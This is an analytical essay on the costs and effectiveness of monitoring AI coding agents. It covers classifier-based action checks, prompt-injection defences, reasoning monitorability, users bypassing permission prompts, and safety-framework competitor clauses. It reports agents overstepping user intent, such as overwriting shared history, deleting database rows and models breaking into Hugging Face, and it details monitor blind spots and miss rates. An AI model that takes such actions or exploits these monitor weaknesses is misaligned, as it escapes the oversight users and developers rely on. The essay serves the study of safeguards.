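The classifier works in two stages. The first stage outputs a single token, yes or no, and its instructions are to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage processes the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. The first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions, so most harmless actions skip the slower second stage.

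If the first stage costs c₁, the second costs c₂ and a fraction f of actions reaches the second, the average cost per action is c₁ + f·c₂. Suppose reasoning costs ten times as much as a one-token answer. With f = 0.085, the two stages cost 1 + 0.085 × 10 = 1.85 units per action, compared with 10 for reasoning about every action. This is Gooen's concentrated tax applied to the monitor itself, since only the actions that reach the second stage incur the cost of reasoning.

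The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results because attackers hide instructions in them. The company also tried showing the classifier only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

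### What the second stage buys and gives up

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: real tool calls by its employees, real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted ("overeager" actions), and synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
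| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 810 of the first stage's 850 false alarms. It also lets through 39 data leaks that the first stage had caught, and roughly one in nine of the overeager actions.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose 1 in 1,000 checked actions is overeager. Over 10,000 checked actions, the second stage would then let through about one more dangerous action and prevent about 810 wrong blocks. If each wrong block takes two minutes of a person's time, the second stage saves 27 hours. If each delays the agent by ten seconds, it saves a little over two hours, which is too little to justify the extra miss if that miss deletes a customer database. This argument for the second stage therefore weakens as wrong blocks waste less time.

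The miss rate for overeager actions is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The false positive rate comes from a much larger sample, but that sample is from Anthropic's engineers, who may use the agent differently from its customers. The figures also describe a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic's *permission modes* now lists Sonnet 5 as the default.

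In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on cases like this, where what the user has authorised is deliberately left unclear.

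### A retry or a restart

Suppose a long job includes 500 harmless actions that the classifier checks. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, the agent should expect two wrong blocks. If blocks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

At 8.5%, it should expect about 42.

If a block ended the session, only 13% of such jobs would finish on the first attempt. An agent that started again after every block would need about 1,600 checked actions, on average, to get through 500 in a row. Auto mode gives the agent the reason for the block and lets it look for a safer way to continue. If each wrong block adds one action, the job takes about 502 actions. The same error rate produces an overhead of about 220% when the agent starts again after each block and 0.4% when it continues.

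Real blocks won't be independent, because a classifier that misreads an action once will probably misread a similar one. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the process if it is running unattended. If 0.4% of actions are wrongly blocked, those blocks alone would reach the 20-denial limit after about 5,000 checked actions. At the first stage's 8.5%, they would reach it after about 235, so using the first stage alone would usually end the 500-action job early. Preventing this is a better reason to keep the second stage than the seconds it saves on each retry.

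In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software company Gusto reports that the classifier blocks at least one action in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But a session with 26 harmless checked actions would have a 10% chance of a wrong block at the classifier's published error rate for harmless actions. Gusto's figure could therefore come from a monitor that stops real dangers or from one that only makes mistakes.

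Accuracy tests also leave out failures of the monitoring service. Claude Code denies an action when Anthropic's server returns no verdict on it, so an outage or a badly configured network can stop an agent even if all its actions are harmless.

### Hardening the classifier

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to test the classifier. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public or private, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

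Apollo designed the attacks to be hard, so the 7% figure doesn't estimate the rate in everyday work. Anthropic's post also doesn't give the hardened classifier's false positive rate, so we can't tell whether it misses fewer attacks partly because it blocks more harmless actions. The extra context may well have reduced both kinds of mistake, since a classifier can approve a harmless upload if the context shows that the repository is private.

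### Other ways to check an agent

OpenAI's coding agent has a similar monitor. The agent works unchecked inside its sandbox and asks a reviewing model for permission to act outside it, so most actions need no review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

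Even if all seven denials were mistakes, the reviewer wrongly blocked at most 1% of the actions it reviewed, or 0.07% of all actions. A published false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which actions it counts. The reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. This isn't directly comparable to auto mode's 17% miss rate, because Anthropic's 52 cases were real.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's tool call comes from the user's request or from outside text. A model rewrites the outside text so that it no longer gives orders. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says a report should be sent. The system then reruns the agent's latest step with the rewritten text. If the agent proposes the same tool call, the call probably follows from the user's request, and the system allows it. If the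 call disappears or changes substantially, the system blocks it.

Running every step twice should roughly double the tokens used, and it did with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Input rose from 22,770 tokens per task to 45,419, and the time per task rose from 14 seconds to 41. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, input tokens rose by only 7%, although the time still almost tripled. These figures come from tests by He and colleagues in which the agents were under attack, and the unprotected Gemini agent was using tokens on the attacker's tasks as well as the user's. Without attacks, Gemini's token overhead would presumably be closer to 100%. The token counts also exclude the model that rewrites the text and helps judge the results.

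With no attack present, AttriGuard lowered the number of tasks that the Llama agent finished from 55 of 92 to 50. Much of the trouble came in travel tasks with up to 18 tool calls. The agent's second run sometimes differed from its first for reasons unrelated to any attack, so AttriGuard blocked legitimate actions. With Gemini, the number of finished tasks rose from 53 to 62. A monitor shouldn't make an agent more capable, so the gain may come from an extra instruction that AttriGuard gives the agent about grouping its tool calls.

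*CommandSans* uses a trained model to mark any words in a tool's output that give instructions to an AI system, then deletes them before the agent reads the rest. It doesn't block any actions or ask the user for approval. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 34% to 3% with no measured loss of usefulness. But a wrong deletion can spoil a task, especially one like AgentPI's in which the agent has to follow instructions in a document.

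### How the overhead fell

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers monitor conversations rather than an agent's actions, and block answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

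Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four later systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They paid people to attack each system and counted the attacks that got detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions.

| System | Computing, as a share of the last generation's | Serious breaches per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
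| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the older classifiers' cost, not of the cost of running the model. If the older classifiers still added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the newest system would add about 0.8% (0.035 × 23.7%). This is a rough estimate, because both the classifiers and the models they guard have changed.

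The savings follow the same formula as auto mode's two stages. In the third system, the first classifier costs a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of the traffic. The average cost is therefore 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times the cost of running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so Anthropic had to make it cheaper to save much more.

One monitor first screens traffic with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already computed. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe passes 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier. But a probe requires access to the model's internals, so an agent builder who rents a model from another company depends on the model's developer to add one.

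The evidence for better security is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. The newest system was breached once in about 198,000 attempts, so its true breach rate could be as high as 28 per million, which is worse than the last generation's measured rate. The newest system's refusal rate is far below the first paper's 0.38%, but it is only a third below the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for the last generation, and it is higher than that of the two-stage system it replaced. Attackers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system, which count toward Leike's development tax but aren't included in an overhead percentage.

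### Cheap monitors that cost a lot elsewhere

A defence that adds little computation can still make a model less useful. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 jailbreak defences on six small open chat models in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*. One was a perplexity check, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable. It used almost no extra tokens and left maths scores unchanged, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it is often the safest default for general-purpose assistants. Yet it refused 43% to 45% of ordinary safe requests, compared with less than 3% for the undefended models, and barely reduced the share of unsafe requests that the models accepted. A developer who compared only accuracy and token use could choose this check without noticing how many safe requests it refuses.

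Self-Defend, which examines the intention behind a request before the model answers, cut the share of unsafe requests that Qwen2-7B accepted from 15% to 0.5%. But the model also refused 52% of safe requests that contained sensitive words, up from 8%, and its score on school maths fell from 80% to 50%. Mistral's maths score fell from 55% to 1%, while Llama 3.1's didn't change. SmoothLLM, which runs altered copies of each request, raised latency and energy use on Llama by more than 400%.

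These models are small and none was working as an agent, so the percentages don't carry over to Claude Code or Codex. The variation between models is still a warning to builders, who often replace an agent's model but keep the same safeguards.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Some monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which can reveal a harmful plan behind an innocent-looking action. OpenAI already monitors its internal agents this way. Guan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) that the company aims to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on the reasoning, because the monitor works only if the reasoning stays informative and legible. The company also tests how well monitors can use that reasoning and plans to report the results for its future frontier models.

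Keeping a model's reasoning readable can take more computing than using a less readable alternative. This extra computing is called a monitorability tax. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, study models that replace written reasoning with a small number of internal states, which makes them cheaper to run but leaves no text to read. For illustration, if such a model performed equally well with 40% less computing, a developer that kept to written reasoning would need 67% more computing (1/0.6 − 1).

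A developer might be able to avoid some of this cost. Ferreira and colleagues tested whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on a planted hint, such as a leaked answer. The monitors' success depended more on the task, and on access to the model's internals, than on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and extra training recovered most or all of the loss. If the reasoning also stayed short, a developer could pay once for the training instead of paying extra on every run.

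### The time people spend on alerts

The computing cost of monitors no longer looks like much of an obstacle, at least for developers that can use probes or two-stage classifiers. When auto mode was new, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* said it might slightly affect token use, cost and latency. Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the classifier in August 2026. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, it stopped charging large companies and cloud customers in September.

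Token counts don't include the time people spend on alerts. In the earlier example, where 1 in 1,000 checked actions is overeager, auto mode would block about 40 harmless actions and eight overeager ones for every 10,000 it checked, so five out of six denials would be mistakes. Auto mode leaves the agent to handle most denials without human review. But a company that wanted to know which denials were signs of an attack would need someone to read them. A million checked actions a month would produce about 4,800 denials. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 400 hours, the work of two or three full-time employees.

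OpenAI considered this cost when it built a model that reviews code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, value each finding as

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(checking) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

where each C is a cost. On code written by OpenAI's agent, 46% of the reviewer's comments led the author to change something. Suppose those comments were correct and the rest weren't, checking a comment takes $5 of an engineer's time, and a false alarm does another $2 of harm. An average comment is then worth making if a correct one saves at least $13. If only one alert in six were correct, a correct one would have to save $40.

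A fraudulent payment would easily meet that threshold, but many small bugs wouldn't. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass slow or noisy safeguards.

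## What users do when safeguards interrupt them

People bypass permission prompts, just as they bypass noisy code reviewers. Claude Code showed these prompts by default until August 2026, and how users responded is good evidence of how much interruption people will accept for safety.

### Approving, allowing and bypassing

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, Anthropic reported in August 2026. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

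The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that. If 1 in 1,000 requested actions is dangerous, a perfectly attentive person would approve 99.9% of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it gets, a higher rate than people do. Users also often reject a plan to get a better one rather than to stop something harmful. Still, the 39% suggests that users will read carefully when their opinion can improve the result.

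Many users avoid the prompts by writing allow-rules, which let the agent run matching shell commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which can run whatever code the agent writes. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removed most of the protection.

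A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command at least once. The 62% combines a drastic choice with a mild one. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" when the agent wants to run a project's tests saves a rule for that test command, which is a sensible way to avoid a pointless question. The share of users who start sessions in bypass mode could also be smaller than a quarter. If a tenth of users always chose bypass mode and each started three times as many sessions as other people, they would account for 25% of sessions.

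### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded whether each tester approved it.

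The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that checks actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the agent had needed approval from both the user and the classifier, it would have been stopped 943 times, only six more than with the classifier alone. Keeping the prompts as a second check would have raised detection by half a percentage point, and users would still have faced every interruption.

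The testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% of dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, so many developers would reach 50 within a working day.

The experiment probably makes people look less careful than they are with their own work. The testers had no stake in the code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline during a session. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly and who might have missed the command at any point.

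Anthropic also sells the product that did better in this experiment. The experiment covers only clearly dangerous commands, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The classifier's published false positive rate comes from Anthropic employees' work, not from this experiment. Anthropic gives no human detection rate for its 52 real overeager actions.

Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, and also worries that project instructions could tell the agent to run a data-stealing helper program before the tests. That command would look routine to a person and quite possibly to a classifier.

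These reservations are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if people were four times as alert with their own code, they would catch 54% of the dangerous commands, well short of 89%.

### Attention outside the experiment

People did much better in an independent study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Ting Yan had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

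Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone much. Some approvals probably also reflected what people wanted, since 30 of 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, they blocked about 68% of the overreach.

Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could allow an action, forbid it or have the assistant ask, and participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action by hand. The comparison isn't clean, because Yan assigned some later participants to the rules group without randomising. Even so, getting fewer prompts didn't make these people more careful.

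*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests from agents. About 48% said they read them carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the prompts cancel out the agent's speed "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 64% often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, as do 61% of those who carefully review most of the agent's code. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those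 who hadn't (70% versus 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard about and how carefully they approved actions.

Older research on security warnings found much the same. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them. Other studies found that people notice a warning less each time they see it (habituation). The design of a warning also affects how people respond, so poor design may explain some of the inattention.

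Most coding agents show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code that script contains, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, so even an attentive user who reads only the prompt would be guessing at what the command does. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without checking, including destructive commands. These developers may be more careful people, but the comparisons also give them something concrete to check.

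### Bypass modes in other agents

Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users of OpenAI's Codex agent switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox and the approval prompts. In OpenAI's internal use, a "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One settings file permanently allowed a command that starts a second Codex agent with its checks turned off. OpenAI's staff presumably know more than most people about the dangers of agents, so ignorance probably doesn't explain their choices.

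Outside counts are rougher. UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from GitHub and reports in *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* that one in five developers let an agent take high-risk actions without human oversight. Choosing "don't ask again" saves a rule in these files. People who publish their private settings may be less cautious than those who don't, and UpGuard has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells security products.

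*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, or 28%. For comparison, a quarter of Claude Code sessions start in a bypass mode. We can't tell whether automatic approval made trouble more likely, because we don't know how common it was among the users behind these reports.

*Agents on a leash* (2026), Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, found much more caution. In it, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% said they block agents from making unapproved changes to a system. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because a few heavy users can account for many bypass sessions, and people may not think of a session as being on autopilot if they are watching the screen. The difference between Salerno's 48% of careful readers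 and Anthropic's 13.6% detection rate suggests that people also tend to report more caution than they practise.

### The new default and its cost

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It had already stopped charging those subscribers for the classifier's tokens. By November, auto mode was the default on every plan and provider, and Anthropic was also making it the default in most of its other Claude apps.

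Before the change, users who kept the default settings had to approve the agent's actions themselves. At the earlier rate of ten cents per approval, 100 prompts a day would cost an employer $10 in working time, none of which appeared in Anthropic's accounts. Now those users get an automatic check, and Anthropic pays for the computing if they are subscribers. Most users don't notice the check, whereas a quarter of sessions had been set up to avoid the prompts.

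Users do notice a safeguard when it adds to their metered usage. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a Codex customer asks why the automatic reviewer accounts for far more turns than the models the customer had chosen, and whether it can be switched off. This is only one customer, and turns don't directly measure spending, but the post suggests that removing the charge matters as well as removing the interruption. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier's separate calls still count towards usage on company and cloud accounts, in sessions where Anthropic's server doesn't do the checking as part of the main request.

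Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make the change. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. That is a large g in the adoption rule, so the change doesn't test how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

A default also applies one setting to people with different habits. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action, because the classifier will sometimes miss what they would have caught. Those people now have to switch back to manual mode to keep the protection they had. Organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in manual mode. Anthropic's experiment suggests that human approval catches far less than the classifier, but a record of human approval may be easier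 to defend to an auditor.

### More work and less harm?

Anthropic reports that at companies and teams that have adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted to a project). But these users chose the mode. People who delegate a lot to agents have the most to gain from fewer prompts, and they might have shipped more code anyway. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their value or the time colleagues spend reviewing them.

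Anthropic could get a better estimate from the change of default, which reached individual and team subscribers in August and large companies and cloud customers later. It could compare how much each group's output changed in the weeks between, counting everyone in a group whether or not they kept the new setting. That would largely remove the effect of enthusiasts choosing the mode.

Its evidence on harm has a different weakness. The sample includes only sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

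These are shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions would then contain serious unrequested harm. The comparison reverses, and auto mode looks worse, whenever auto sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

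That could happen if the safety systems also flag attempts the classifier has blocked, or because auto sessions run longer and contain more actions. But a longer session does more work, so auto mode could cause less harm per finished task even if it doesn't cause less per session. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the flagging rates and the number of actions in each group.

### Refusing interruptions or refusing safety

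Users may be willing to give up something for safety but refuse a safeguard that takes a lot of their time and protects them very little. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is for a dangerous action and people catch 13.6% of those, they have to answer about 7,350 prompts to stop one. If each prompt takes ten seconds, valued at ten cents, that costs $735. At the 5% detection rate of a long session it costs $2,000, though this is probably too high because a reflexive click likely takes less than ten seconds. Someone whose files are backed up could reasonably decide that this isn't worth it.

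Users also keep watching the agent after they stop approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to intervening when something goes wrong. Intervening helps with a bad plan, but it may come too late to stop a payment or the deletion of a database.

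Customers' reports suggest that people will also accept interruptions for a few important actions. Vorwerck interviewed staff at three companies that use auto mode. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated the prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous. One engineer, Kai Zhou, began building an automatic checker to approve the routine 90% of actions and send the rest to a person. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health requires the agent to ask before messaging other people.

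Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, but their habits fit Gooen's idea of a large safety tax on a few actions. They also fit what developers told Wu and colleagues. When asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of those who answered wanted limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions. In Salerno's survey, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. So some people in bypass mode may be relying on a sandbox, and the 25% figure doesn't distinguish them from people with no protection.

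Others may think the risk is small. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against coding agents. Attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded in 0.09% of attempts in bypass mode and never in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19% of attempts with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. The attacks were developed against an older Claude model, so the two companies' results may not be directly comparable. But if these rates are roughly right, a Codex user gives up much more protection by refusing the monitor than a Claude Code user does. If users mostly respond to risk, Codex users should be more willing to keep it on.

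Anthropic is well placed to find out what users object to when they refuse safeguards. It once asked many users who had chosen another starting mode, including bypass mode, whether to switch to auto mode. They had to make an active choice, so their answers are better evidence than the behaviour of people who accept a default. If most bypass users said yes and stayed in auto mode, they were probably using bypass mode to avoid interruptions. If most said no, even though the classifier was free and rarely stopped them, they would be refusing a much smaller burden.

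To separate the possible reasons, Anthropic would need to report how many of the refusals came from people working in a sandbox and whether users left auto mode after a mistaken block. Comparing accounts that pay for the classifier with those that don't would help show how much the price matters.

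## Whether competition drives safeguards out

Anthropic gave up the revenue from its classifier checks, but those checks cost little and let the agent work for longer. In the race model, competition is most likely to drive out safeguards that are expensive and attract no customers, because a rival that skips them gets ahead. So far, competition has had a clearer effect on AI companies' promises than on the safeguards they use. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause development, citing competition. Six months later, OpenAI introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, even though Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

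### Competitor clauses

Many large developers publish a safety framework, which explains which dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. The frameworks mostly cover catastrophes. OpenAI's covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it wouldn't apply to an invoice agent that pays a fraudster. But the safeguards it describes include monitoring and restricted permissions. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also cover what happens if rivals are less careful.

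In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If a rival releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

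Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. One problem is that the least careful rival can set the minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10 and one rival releases an equally capable model with safeguards that score 3. OpenAI could then drop to 4 and still meet the requirement to stay more protective, even if every other company is still at 8.

The condition about overall risk is stricter, but how much it restrains OpenAI depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 100 criminals want a model's help with a cyberattack, and 90 of them would switch to an unguarded rival if OpenAI's model refused. Removing OpenAI's safeguard would then add only ten attacks. This reasoning doesn't apply to accidents, because a rival's careless invoice agent doesn't affect OpenAI's customers. Removing a safeguard from OpenAI's own agent would bring back every accident the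 safeguard had prevented.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes a similar distinction. For deliberate misuse, the company may consider rivals' safeguards when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If similar models have few safeguards, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The criteria for risks from misaligned models or automated AI research don't include this comparison, except for security against model theft, where the company may accept security that matches what other developers apply to similar models.

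That wording is in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published on April 17, 2026, which also raised the security standard for misuse risks. A company can therefore tighten its safeguards while leaving itself room to relax them later.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

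Some of the policy's promises do depend on competitors. They apply to models that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay.

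| Company | How competitors affect its safeguards | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may relax them after a rival's release, if it announces this and stays more protective than the rival | Added April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | It may treat rivals' weak safeguards as a reason its own model adds little misuse risk | In the version of April 2026 |
| Anthropic | It promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards | Rewritten February 2026 |

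These promises don't require a delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the most dangerous case in the race model. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. The condition about all competitors is also hard to meet. If each of four competitors has an independent 90% chance of making a strong safety case, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

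### Was Anthropic's change a result of the race?

Anthropic's explanation closely follows the race argument. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one careful developer paused, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

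But Anthropic also says in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before keeping it required any sacrifice. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outside observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such commitment by an AI company worthless.

This is good evidence that competition weakens promises about very expensive future safeguards. It is much weaker evidence about safeguards already in use, because the new policy commits Anthropic to maintain or improve some of them whatever its competitors do. For example, Anthropic promises to keep using classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. That promise has become much less expensive to keep because later versions cost far less to run.

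The policy also fits two different kinds of developer. Shlegeris's "rushed reasonable developer" would refuse to pause alone because it thinks a careless rival would do more harm. A developer that didn't want to make sacrifices for safety would also refuse, and could give the same explanation. They should behave differently with a clear lead, because the first would use it to slow down. If Anthropic gets such a lead, whether it keeps its promise to delay will be a good test of which kind it is.

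### A monitor with 20% overhead

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is harder to reconcile with the race argument. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company required a new monitoring system whenever models at least as capable as Sol, one of its 2026 models, used tools in training or testing. For Astra, a more capable model, it required the system whenever the model used tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which classifiers read the model's internal activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. The investigators examine the agent's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts page staff, who must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that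 the alert was a false alarm.

OpenAI's safety monitoring uses roughly 20% extra inference compute, though this varies considerably between workloads, and OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the extra compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). By the rule of thumb mentioned earlier, computer security defences stop being widely adopted at about half that overhead.

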